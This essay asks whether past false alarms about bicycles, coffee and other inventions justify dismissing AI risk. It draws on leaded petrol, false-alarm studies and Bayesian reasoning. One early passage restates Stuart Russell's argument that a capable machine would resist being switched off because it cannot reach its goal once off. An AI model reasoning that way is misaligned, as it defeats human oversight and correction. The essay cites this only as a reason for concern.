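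Discounting an alarm works only if people are nearly as likely to raise it about a safe technology as about a dangerous one. That is plausible for a columnist's unease, but less so for a warning from people who know the technology well. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI: "At the rise of every technology innovation, people have been scared." Etzioni attributed this fear to not knowing what a technology will do to us. Russell replies that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky all raised concerns about AI, and that nobody could call them unqualified to discuss it.

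Even where past fears justify discounting a new alarm, they don't weaken the reasons behind it. One of Russell's reasons is that a very capable machine will resist being switched off, even if it has no wish to live, because it can't reach the goal people gave it once it is off. That argument may be wrong, but people's earlier worries about the telephone have no bearing on whether it is. A critic could instead say that engineers will be able to build machines without such fixed goals, which is what Russell recommends.

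Thierer did look at reasons when he discussed violent video games. He asked questions that would be just as useful if there had never been a panic about comic books: whether there was good evidence that the games made children violent, whether upbringing could explain the violence instead, and whether parents could deal with the problem without a ban.

In *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* (2026), Kumar, Themelis and colleagues at Boston University suggest that writers and academics accept poor arguments against AI because it threatens their work and status. They add that this explanation doesn't refute the arguments, and then check the arguments themselves. For instance, they estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything an average American does. If the figures are right, an individual has little reason to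 worry about the climate effect of their own chatbot use, whatever the critics' motives. Kumar and colleagues have no such figure for the worry that people will lose skills by leaving their thinking to AI. They allow that this may be the usual panic about a new information technology, but say that nobody can dismiss it.

### Track record

1. Most past alarms about new technologies were false.
2. The alarm about AI is an alarm of the same kind, and nothing known about AI sets it apart.
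3. Therefore, the alarm about AI is probably false.

Unlike discounting, this would give a reason to feel safe. It is also a respectable way to reason, and insurers price policies in much the same way. Feifer argues this way from past critics, and the first episode of his podcast included the question, "Why can't we trust our own history?"

The word "most" makes the first premise a claim about a base rate, so supporting it requires a count of past alarms that includes the ones that came true. The fourteen claims about bicycles, novels, calculators and the Walkman are not a fair sample, but so few of them failed outright that the premise is far from obvious. A collection of technologies that people now accept also tends to leave out the ones that proved harmful, which is a form of survivorship bias.

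The second premise depends on the choice of reference class. Quillette points out that 95 percent of new consumer products and 90 percent of start-ups fail, and concludes that scepticism about new things is well warranted. This is a poor reply, because a failed product usually disappears from the shops and hurts hardly anyone. But it shows how easily someone can find a class of new things with a discouraging record.

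A track record is only a starting point, and people can revise their view for specific reasons. Most headaches are harmless, but a doctor who knows this should still act on a scan that shows a tumour. The better the record, the stronger those reasons have to be, but the record can't show that they are mistaken.

Some warnings should not count as failures even though the harm they warned of never happened. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 milligrams is safe, and the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Each warning was reasonable, because the doctor said only that the dose might kill, not that it would.

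Alexander thinks critics of SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for the largest AI models, made the patient's mistake. They argued that safety advocates had worried about each larger size of model, and that each had turned out to be safe.

Alexander limits the point in two ways. The danger must grow at each step, as it does with a drug, so the point doesn't excuse someone who predicts at every election that the winners will abolish elections. And a person who said that disaster was nearly certain should lose credibility quickly when it doesn't come. The comparison with a drug also assumes that AI becomes dangerous at some level of ability, which a sceptic might deny. Alexander defends this assumption by saying it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems in the year 2500. He seems very likely to be right about that, now that Mythos is good at finding flaws in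 software, but it is a much weaker claim than saying AI will one day threaten everyone.

### Dismissal

1. Past fears about bicycles, novels and the Walkman were silly.
2. Fears about AI resemble them.
3. Therefore, fears about AI are silly.

This is the curated-history argument, which holds that a present fear is foolish because a chosen set of past fears looks foolish now. It takes the least effort to follow, which may be why it does so well on social media.

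The argument would work only if a claim that resembles a false claim were itself likely to be false. This is sometimes true. For example, a new perpetual motion machine's resemblance to earlier ones is a good reason to doubt it, because they failed for a reason that applies to any such machine. But the new claim has to share whatever made the old one false. The warning about "bicycle face" was false because balancing and grimacing do not disfigure anyone. A critic would have to find a similar mistake in a warning about AI, such as a harm with no plausible cause. The critic could then point out that mistake directly and would have little need for the comparison to bicycles.

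Old and new warnings usually resemble each other only in tone. The writers sound worried, mention children or the end of civilization, and want the authorities to act. A well-founded warning would share these features. Someone who dismisses a warning for this reason is judging it by its resemblance to other warnings, and can do so without knowing what it claims. As Quillette puts it, "Argument by analogy displaces argument on the merits."

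Russell has collected some arguments of this kind from articles and conferences. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Another is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so no machine ever will. He says they hardly merit refutation. Their premises are true, as those of the curated-history argument sometimes are, but their conclusions don't follow.

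### Scott Alexander and the halibut

Alexander's essay "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument" is the fullest attempt to work out what people mean by such arguments. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast released an audio reading of it on 3 May 2024. Alexander was responding to a long Twitter thread about old fears of coffee. He summarized its message as saying that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too.

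Coffee was already a favourite example, and HumanProgress' *Pessimists Archive Podcast Ep 9* is a transcript of an episode devoted to it. The example is awkward because rebels did meet in coffee houses, as rulers had feared. The Ottoman sultan Murad IV had personal reasons for that fear, since Rotondi reports for History.com that soldiers known to frequent the cafes had killed Murad's brother and uncle.

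Alexander usually replies that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asks how anyone knows that AI isn't one of those. He says the people he argues with always seem surprised by this. He first looked for a sensible general principle behind the examples, but neither of the two he considered explained the one about coffee. The first was that most technologies don't go wrong, but people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. The second was that the world never ends, but those two scares were about many deaths, not about everyone dying, and disasters with many deaths have happened, including the Black Death and the Second World War.

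He then wrote a parody with the same structure, which says that somebody once wrongly thought halibut weren't a kind of fish, and "Therefore, AI is also a kind of fish." Nobody would accept this argument, and he asked why it should be more convincing when it is about coffee.

The parody is a fair criticism of dismissal but a little unfair to the other versions of the argument. A mistaken fear of an earlier invention has at least something in common with a fear of AI, while a mistake about halibut has nothing to do with it. Alexander seems to have felt this, because he went on to consider three more charitable readings.

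On the first, the example is an existence proof, showing that alarms can be wrong and that people should therefore be humble. He thought this achieved very little, because it refutes only someone who is absolutely certain, and few people are. He compared it to a lottery, where someone confident of losing has no reason to be less confident on hearing that somebody else once won.

The second reading is that the coffee example triggers a heuristic, or rule of thumb. It is meant to remind people of other panics they know about, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, until they feel that such fears usually come to nothing. But people also remember cases in which they worried too little. Alexander's examples include tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To justify the heuristic, someone would have to show that people panic needlessly more often than they worry too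 little. Alexander thought that no one had shown this and that it might be impossible to show. He admitted that insisting on such proof would rule out more than 90 percent of public argument.

He had made a similar point in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), where he warned against ignoring people because a bias explains their view. Everyone is biased all the time, so either side can make this argument. If one person says that humans tend to panic, another can say that they tend to ignore danger.

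On the third reading, coffee is one piece of evidence among many. Alexander compared this to someone arguing that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. Good tanks don't prove this alone, but any case is made up of individual pieces of evidence, and the tanks might reasonably count for a little. How much they count depends on how the person came across them. Someone who went looking for Russian advantages could be expected to find one among a hundred possibilities, so the tanks should change almost nobody's mind. They would count for more if the person had picked an aspect of the war at random.

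A thread about coffee is much more like the first case, since its author was looking for a fear that had come to nothing. Alexander added that even a random sample of all past fears would not mean much, because we have much better evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous. That seems right for specialists but less clearly so for people who don't know how to weigh that evidence, and he said little about them.

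He ended by saying that he still didn't know what people who make the argument are thinking, and he asked readers to tell him if they caught him doing the same.

### Rutherford and Szilard

In *Of myths and moonshine* (November 2014), Russell replied to people who thought that dangerous AI was impossible or centuries away. He recalled that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on radioactivity, described hopes of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in which neutrons would release energy from one atom after another. Russell concluded that the discovery that makes something possible can come only hours after an expert calls it impossible.

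Alexander had liked this example, but he later saw that it had the same form as the argument about coffee. His hostile paraphrase was that "there is at least one thing that was possible," and therefore superintelligent AI is possible too. People have also correctly called many things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

The admission is fair, but Russell used his example to support a weaker claim than the one in the coffee thread. He wrote that none of this proves AI will be the end of the world, and he used Rutherford only against people who were sure that it couldn't be. This is the humility version of the argument, aimed at sceptics instead of alarmists. It is as sound as the version aimed at alarmists and establishes as little. Russell's positive reasons to worry came from separate arguments about machines that pursue badly chosen goals.

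The story is also more complicated than people usually make it. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces the report in *The Times*, in which Rutherford discusses what happens when protons strike atoms. He called this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and he was right. Alexander wrote that Rutherford had declared nuclear chain reactions impossible, but the report does not mention them. Szilard had only an idea in 1933. In March 1939 he first saw uranium give off the neutrons that a chain reaction would require.

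The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release atomic energy, and deliberately played down the possibility because he dreaded a new weapon. A commenter on the blog found this hard to believe of a scientist, and Rutherford's private fears are difficult to prove. If Jenkin is right, the most famous example of a complacent expert was in fact worried. Either way, people who worry about AI have been sharing a cropped quotation from an old newspaper, much as their opponents do.

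### The busy listener

The best defence of the argument from past fears is that most people have neither the time nor the training to check each alarm themselves. Someone who hears twenty alarms a year would need twenty weeks to check them if each took a week. A rule such as "ignore scares about new gadgets" is right often enough and takes no time to apply. One of Alexander's readers suggested a more specific rule that also makes some sense, which is to distrust warnings from people who gain if you believe them.

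Alexander had himself written about rules like this in a set of parables. In one, a security guard comes to assume that every noise in the night is the wind and stops getting up to look. He is right 99.9 percent of the time, and Alexander says his employer could replace him with a rock that has "There are no robbers" written on it. In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the rock's message is useful. It would help a nervous guard who thought every noise was equally likely to be a robber, as long as he still got up when he heard things being smashed.

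Mowshowitz makes the same case for a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin. In his invented example, she sees 160,000 patients over forty years and misses three cancers, one of which nobody could have cured. That is one avoidable death for every 80,000 patients, and she spares many people needless tests and treatment. She may well do less harm than a colleague who investigates everything.

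The defence works well for the doctor because each of her mistakes harms one person, but it works much less well where a single mistake could do enormous harm. Another of Alexander's parables is about an island whose volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Advisers who always say it won't erupt are nearly always right, so the queen promotes them over the ones who study the lava, and after five hundred years nobody at court is watching the volcano. People who fear that AI could kill everyone think they are in the same position as the islanders. They may be wrong, but nobody can show that by citing a rule that is usually right.

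Familiarity can also mislead people with experience and training. The Association for Psychological Science calls rules of thumb "amazing time savers", but also describes a group of avalanche victims, nearly all of them experienced skiers and almost half with some formal training in avalanche awareness. They thought the slopes were safe because they always had been before. Without a comparison to experienced skiers who returned safely, this example can't show that experience made an accident more likely, but the victims' experience clearly didn't prevent their accidents.

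The defence therefore applies to a listener who decides not to spend an evening on AI risk, or who leaves the question to people who have studied it, but it doesn't apply to those people. If a columnist, an investor or an AI researcher says that this fear is wrong because past fears were wrong, the listener learns nothing, however many experts say it, because they are only repeating the listener's own rule. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about professional debunkers. Anyone could have said that a psychic was using a trick, but James Randi, the magician who exposed psychics, was valuable because he could show exactly how each trick worked.

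## Does it matter how the examples were chosen?

An argument from a track record depends on which past alarms someone counts. If a person collects only fears that look foolish today, every fear in the collection will look foolish, whether people in the past were good or bad at spotting danger. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the way cases were chosen makes them unlike the whole group. It doesn't require dishonesty, because someone who enjoys old newspapers and saves the funny articles will produce the same result without meaning to.

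### What a collection of foolish fears leaves out

Old technologies fall into four groups, depending on whether people warned of a serious danger and whether the danger was real.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| People warned of it | Leaded petrol | "Bicycle face" |
| Hardly anyone warned of it | Refrigerants that damage the ozone layer | Countless ordinary inventions |

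Most of the items that people share from the Pessimists Archive belong in the same cell as bicycle face. A researcher would need everything in the top row to find out how often warnings are right. The researcher would also need the bottom row to find out whether warnings help distinguish dangerous inventions from safe ones, because they don't if people warn about both equally often.

Feifer made the selection stricter by limiting the podcast to "totally settled" subjects. When a product turns out to be harmful, governments often ban it or manufacturers redesign it, so it stops being part of ordinary life and old warnings about it aren't funny. People who said around 1930 that hydrogen airships were too dangerous for passengers were right, and hardly anyone shares their warnings as a joke. This is survivorship bias, in which only the cases that passed some test are left to count.

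These technologies lasted because people kept wanting them, even when they caused harm, as cars did. Several warnings about the subjects the archive covers most often were therefore at least partly right, such as the one about loud headphones. This makes the selection less biased than some critics suppose, but nobody can correct for the remaining bias without knowing how many warnings are missing.

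### The Argument from Overestimation

In 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, set out this objection in detail in response to Andreessen's essay and LeCun's remarks at the Munk Debate. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher on the opposing side, had said AI was unprecedented because it could design and produce improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had made "that very argument" about computers fifty years earlier, and pointed to the Pessimists Archive. He had also mentioned Socrates's opposition to writing and the Catholic Church's opposition to the printing press.

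The post reconstructs the reasoning as follows and calls it the Argument from Overestimation:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. Therefore, people probably overestimate the risks of AI.

The writer objects that fire, writing, trains, printing and computers all turned out to be safe, and that people cite them for that reason. Such examples can support only a narrower premise, that people usually overestimate the risks of technologies *that turned out to be safe*. This is true but nearly trivial, since any warning of serious harm from a safe technology is an overestimate. The narrower premise applies to AI only if AI will turn out to be safe, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The writer therefore accuses Andreessen and LeCun of begging the question.

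The charge succeeds against anyone whose only evidence is the list. But the original first premise doesn't mention AI or assume anything about it, and someone could support it with other evidence. Suppose a historian drew 200 warnings at random from old newspapers, without knowing how they had turned out, and found that 160 were false. The historian would have a fair reason to think that most alarms are false, and could apply that conclusion to AI without begging the question. Critics might still raise the separate objection that AI belongs in a different reference class.

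The post considers this reply improbable because, if most technologies were safe from the start, it would be hard to explain why anyone ever set up regulators. This argument is weak. Cities inspect restaurant kitchens even though most meals are safe, because a few bad ones can make a lot of people ill. Regulators exist because some products are dangerous, which is compatible with most products being safe and most alarms being false.

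The writer gives more credit to another reply, that existing rules will make AI safe as they have made other products safe. In some places, for instance, the law already requires lenders to explain why they turned someone down, including when they use AI. The writer doubts that rules made for other purposes will cover dangers nobody foresaw. The reply also changes the argument a good deal, because someone who expects regulation to keep AI safe is relying on people to take the dangers seriously.

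The writer is careful to add that a bad argument for the safety of AI is no evidence that AI is unsafe.

### The warnings about leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, which allowed manufacturers to build more powerful engines. The leaded fuel went on sale in February 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed a company, Ethyl, to sell it. Du Pont, a chemical firm that owned about a third of General Motors, made most of the additive. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous.

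In October 1924, five men died after working with tetraethyl lead at a New Jersey refinery. According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, the workers suddenly went insane from intense exposure to the concentrated chemical. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Odd Gas Kills One, Makes Four Insane". At Standard Oil's first press conference, a spokesman said he had no idea what had happened and told reporters that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest".

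The companies treated the deaths as a problem of factory safety, because the fuel sold to drivers would contain only about one part of the additive in a thousand. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead poisoning, and Yandell Henderson of Yale, an expert on poisonous gases, disagreed. Both said that spreading lead so widely would be a catastrophic mistake. In a letter to Hugh Cumming, the US Surgeon General, Henderson (1925) complained that New York's Public Health Council had just virtually authorized the sale of the fuel to the public. He wanted Cumming to appoint a commission of inquiry as soon as possible.

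Cumming called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. According to Cosmos' *Pioneering doctor was against lead in petrol*, Hamilton told the conference that the danger to the general public was far more important than the danger to factory workers, and she doubted that any measure could protect people once leaded petrol was in wide use.

Frank Howard of the Ethyl company told the same conference that the additive was an "apparent gift of God". Executives also said they had no alternative to it. *Ethyl lead gas history* calls this claim false, and General Motors' own researchers had been testing alcohol as a remedy for knocking. Cumming then appointed a committee, which examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, over a few months. It reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that conditions might become very different if the fuel became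 widely used, and it asked for further study.

For the next few decades, much of the research came from scientists paid by the industry. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, fifty years passed before scientific, legal and regulatory challenges had any influence. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, mostly because of the change in petrol, though manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans. Lead harms children's developing brains at levels that cause no obvious illness, so several generations grew up with a damaging exposure they could hardly have noticed. Quillette adds that the exposure may have caused the century's crime boom, but that claim is much more disputed.

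Hamilton's warning was specific and public, and the authorities did not act on it, so there is little doubt about the consequences. It is as clear an example of a sound warning as bicycle face is of a false one. Yet a cropped headline about an "odd gas" that makes people insane could still make the episode look silly. It would fit in well among the archive's clippings, and ordinary motorists did not go insane from buying gasoline. The harm that followed was less dramatic than the headline and affected far more people.

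The public quickly forgot the warnings. When Chicago banned the sale of leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had reported on city and state bans in the 1920s.

Radium is a similar case. About 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with it between 1917 and 1924, pointing their brushes with their tongues, and eighteen of them had died by 1931. Harrison Martland began publishing warnings about radium in 1925, as the sociologist Allan Mazur describes in *Why Do We Worry About Trace Poisons?* (1996). Other dangers came with little or no warning. Doctors used X-rays to shrink the infected tonsils of thousands of American children, including Mazur, and researchers later found that the treatment caused thyroid cancer. Midgley later developed Freon, a refrigerant that seemed safe because it didn't burn or poison anyone.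 Scientists first warned in 1974 that such chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. A presentation by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that international action from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

### Lists of ignored warnings

Like the archive's examples, leaded petrol, radium and Freon were selected for how they turned out. They appear here because the danger was real. They can show that a list of foolish fears is incomplete, but not how many sound warnings it omits. A reader who saw only these cases might conclude that every new chemical is a disaster.

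The best-known collection of this kind comes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body, which published two volumes of case studies in 2001 and 2013. The introduction to the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, says that the first examined "a selection" of hazards and asked whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. In every case in the first volume, somebody gave a warning and nobody took preventive action. The second volume has a chapter on leaded petrol. The two volumes may be an excellent guide to how institutions ignore warnings, but they can't show how often a warning deserves attention, because the editors started with cases of harm.

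The editors also looked for precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary. While preparing the first volume, they invited industry representatives to submit examples, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner then searched systematically for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. They looked for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

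They set two conditions for accepting a case. A regulator must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", which they defined as at least 67 percent, that the activity didn't pose that risk. For the evidence, they relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, and on individual journal articles only when there was no review. Their full list of cases gives these totals:

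| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the four false positives was the swine flu scare of 1976. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one of them died. The strain resembled the flu of 1918, and experts unanimously advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease. The disease affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, and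 fewer than one in a million of the others. The epidemic never came, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The case shows that excessive caution can also kill people, though Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time, which seems fair.

The other false positives were a cancer warning on saccharin, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a blight. Four cases out of 88 is less than 5 percent, but the figure depends heavily on how a false positive is defined. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many parents into refusing the vaccine, but Hansen and Tickner leave it out because no regulator acted on it. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but most of the fears in the Pessimists Archive never led to regulation either. Counting all eleven alarms that regulators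 did not act on as false would raise the total to 15, or 17 percent. That would be too many, because one of them concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

The 32 undecided cases make a bigger difference. Showing that something is safe is much harder than showing that it is dangerous. Hansen and Tickner give the example of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If all 32 fears eventually proved groundless, false alarms would make up 47 of the 88 cases, or 53 percent. The share could therefore be anywhere from about 5 percent to more than half, even if everyone accepted the other verdicts. Some of those verdicts are also debatable. The flavouring monosodium glutamate, for example, is listed as a real risk, though the evidence that it harms people in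 normal amounts is weak. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try.

Hansen and Tickner also selected their sample, though in an unusual direction. They started with warnings that critics had already called false, and took most of their cases from four books and reports. They cite one of these, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, for 28 of the 88 cases, but accept only two of those 28 as false positives, saccharin and food irradiation.

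If critics are good at recognizing false alarms, a sample drawn from their books should contain far more false alarms than an ordinary sample would. Finding only four is therefore quite damaging to the critics. Their lists included acid rain, global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, so they were evidently choosing regulations they disliked, and not only fears that had clearly proved false. But we can't infer much from this result about alarms in general, because the most obvious false alarms may have been left out of these books once nobody was still arguing about them. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that regulators missed. That comparison requires counting both kinds of mistake in the same group of decisions, and they counted only the false positives.

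Mazur used a better sample for a later book, reviewed in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had written up as public controversies by 1977. Lawless had chosen them for the alarm they caused, when it was still uncertain whether many of them were right. A generation later, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

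By that count, 58 percent of the alarms were sound. Lawless's team had found more than 200 episodes and picked 45 for detailed study, hoping they would be representative but following no strict criteria. Even if Mazur's 31 had been a random sample, a sample that small would leave a margin of error from about 41 to 74 percent. His cases also come from one country and concern only health. They are still much stronger evidence than either side's favourite stories, and they make it hard to believe that nearly all past alarms were foolish.

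Lawless could include only warnings that had caused a public stir. A reviewer in *Choice*, quoted on the publisher's page for Mazur's book, pointed out that no comparable study exists of warnings that were neither heeded nor hyped but later proved true.

### A graveyard of scientific theories

Philosophers of science have had much the same debate about a list of scientific theories. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed twelve once-successful theories that scientists later rejected, including the theories that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and that heat is a fluid called caloric. Some philosophers concluded that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* calls this reasoning the pessimistic induction. The argument from the Pessimists Archive has the same structure, with failed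 warnings in place of failed theories.

In *Historical Inductions*, Mizrahi objects that Laudan cherry-picked his cases, and that Peter Vickers did the same in a longer list of twenty in 2013. All the theories on such a list are false because the author was looking for false ones. Mizrahi adds that people can cherry-pick without realizing it. He also doesn't think the lists work as counterexamples. If the claim is that successful theories are *usually* close to the truth, a few failures don't refute it, just as a few college dropouts with high test scores don't show that the test is useless. Similarly, a page of foolish fears refutes only the claim that warnings are always right.

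Besides criticizing the lists, Mizrahi drew random samples. He first searched three dictionaries of science and a companion to its history for the word "theory", found 124 instances and used a random number generator to pick 40. Scientists had abandoned 15 percent of these theories, or 27 percent if the disputed ones count as abandoned. *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* describes a second sample, for which he also searched for "entity" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries and again picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 32 of the things these entries described, had abandoned three and disagreed about five.

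This was progress, because critics could now examine a stated method instead of trading examples. The blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) praises the idea but finds two problems with it. Three of the four reference books describe present-day science, so they probably leave out many discarded theories. Recent theories have also had less time to fail. Mizrahi correctly answers that the dictionaries have entries on some discarded theories, but this doesn't show that they include as many as a dictionary printed in 1850 would have.

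Both problems would affect a study of technology fears. A researcher who drew inventions at random from a modern encyclopedia would find too few that people had abandoned because they were dangerous. Someone who judged leaded petrol in 1935 would probably have counted Hamilton's warning as a failure.

The dispute also shows why comparing counts from separate lists is a mistake. Mizrahi took 50 random search results from life-science articles, found 32 currently accepted ideas in them, and pointed out that this was more than twice as many as the twelve on Laudan's list. But Laudan chose how many examples to list and could have added more. Only proportions within a single sample can show how common failure is.

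Another difficulty, which Samuel Ruhmkorff raises in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, is that projecting the past failure rate onto current theories ignores attrition. Scientists have kept discarding bad theories, so the ones that remain may be better than the original mixture. Ruhmkorff prefers arguments about particular fields to a single argument about all of science. For technology, that would mean separate failure rates for warnings about, say, chemicals, children's entertainment and machines at work, which seems much more useful than one rate for everything new.

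### A dataset of technology alarms

In *marcel2's quick takes*, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum suggested in 2023 doing something similar for technology. marcel2 was responding to writers such as Grady and Castro, who had cited past panics as a reason not to rush into regulating AI. marcel2 had asked several people in AI safety whether anyone had compiled past predictions that a technology would bring catastrophe, and none knew of such a collection. marcel2 proposed spending up to $20,000 on researchers who could produce a spreadsheet in about two months.

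marcel2 wanted the spreadsheet to record more than whether each prediction came true. It should note whether several of the people building the technology had thought it dangerous, and whether the warning could have stood up to scrutiny at the time, without hindsight. These would be valuable additions. If warnings from builders came true much more often than warnings from newspaper columnists, the average for all warnings would be a poor guide to either.

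The proposal gives less detail on how to choose the cases, which matters most. marcel2 thinks that fears about AI stand up well to criticism, and a researcher with the same view could easily produce a list full of cases like Hamilton's. One reader of a longer version of the proposal suggested a good test of fairness, which is whether the dataset includes "grey goo". In the early 2000s some people feared that tiny self-copying machines might consume everything on Earth. Around 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expected advanced nanotechnology within about ten years and called for strict international control, but the engineering proved far too difficult. The reader noted that some of the people who took these fears seriously now work on AI risk, so a dataset that left grey goo out would be hard to trust.

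To get a fair sample, researchers would have to choose the technologies before looking at the warnings. They could draw them at random from lists made at the time, such as patent records or world's fair catalogues, which would include inventions that later disappeared. They could then read a fixed set of newspapers and journals from each invention's first twenty years, record every warning of serious harm, and count the inventions that prompted none. Most patents are for obscure inventions, so the researchers would probably limit themselves to products that reached a certain number of users. That limit would bring back some survivorship bias, because people may drop a dangerous product before it becomes popular.

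To find dangers that nobody foresaw, researchers would need a second sample that started from known harms and worked backwards. They would have to keep it separate from the first, because adding Freon and the tonsil treatments to the first sample on the grounds that they were harmful would repeat the mistake the study was meant to correct.

For each warning, the researchers should copy the exact words and record who gave it, what evidence that person had, what they stood to gain, and how much harm they predicted and by when. One team could do this before another looked up the outcomes, so that nobody could exaggerate or soften a claim to fit the result. In the second team, at least two people would need to score each case separately and report how often they disagreed. They could use the tests for a false alarm, with separate categories for harms that people prevented and questions that nobody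 can settle. The Y2K computer bug would belong at least partly with the prevented harms, because programmers spent years fixing it before January 2000.

Predictions of human extinction would need special treatment because, as marcel2 mentions in passing, nobody would be here to record one that came true. Historians will therefore find that all such predictions have failed, whether the danger was tiny or large. They can still learn something from smaller disasters and near misses, and from checking whether the reasons behind each prediction were sound.

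As of December 2026, nobody seems to have built the dataset. Mazur's 31 cases are still the closest substitute, and they stop in 1971. Cost should be less of an obstacle than in 2023 because AI systems can now do much of the reading, though people would still have to agree on how to score the hard cases. Łukasik's collection of technological promises, published this year with its documentation, shows that one person can turn old press items into data that other researchers can check.

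## How far should past false alarms lower an estimate of danger?

Even with a complete dataset of past alarms, somebody would still have to work out what it implies about a new technology. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising an estimate when new evidence comes in. It is simplest with odds. A 10 percent chance that something is true means odds of 1 to 9, one chance that it is true against nine that it isn't. The rule is then a single multiplication:

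new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in 2000, when about 0.9 percent of Americans died. People aged 75 or over made up 57 percent of those who died but only 5.6 percent of those who survived, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. Learning that a randomly chosen American was 75 or over therefore multiplies the odds that this person died by about 10, and the chance rises from 0.9 percent to about 8 percent.

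### An alarm as a signal

In this invented example, 100 of every 1,000 new technologies do serious harm, so the chance of harm is 10 percent before anyone has raised an alarm about a particular one. People raise alarms about 95 percent of the harmful technologies and 90 percent of the harmless ones, which makes 95 justified alarms and 810 false ones. The chance that a technology is harmful, given an alarm, is therefore 95 in 905, or about 10.5 percent. The alarm raises the estimate very little because its likelihood ratio is about 1.06 (95 percent divided by 90 percent).

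Andreessen describes roughly this situation when he says that every important new technology has set off a moral panic. Nine alarms in ten are false, so a sensible person would pay them little attention. But ignoring an alarm only leaves the estimate of danger where it was before the alarm, which here is 10 percent, not zero.

Now suppose people are more discriminating, and raise the alarm about 90 percent of harmful technologies and 30 percent of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an alarm raises the odds of harm from 1:9 to 3:9, and the chance of harm from 10 to 25 percent. Most of the alarms are still false, 270 out of 360. A collector could fill an archive with them, even though each alarm should more than double your estimate of the danger. False alarms outnumber true ones because harmless technologies are much more common, and doctors have the same problem when they screen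 healthy people for a rare disease.

An alarm can lower the estimate only if people are more likely to warn about a harmless technology than about a harmful one. That is conceivable, since Freon was harmful and hardly anyone worried about it for decades. But to lower the estimate from 10 percent to 1 percent, people would have to be eleven times as likely to warn about a harmless technology, and nobody has produced evidence of a ratio anywhere near that.

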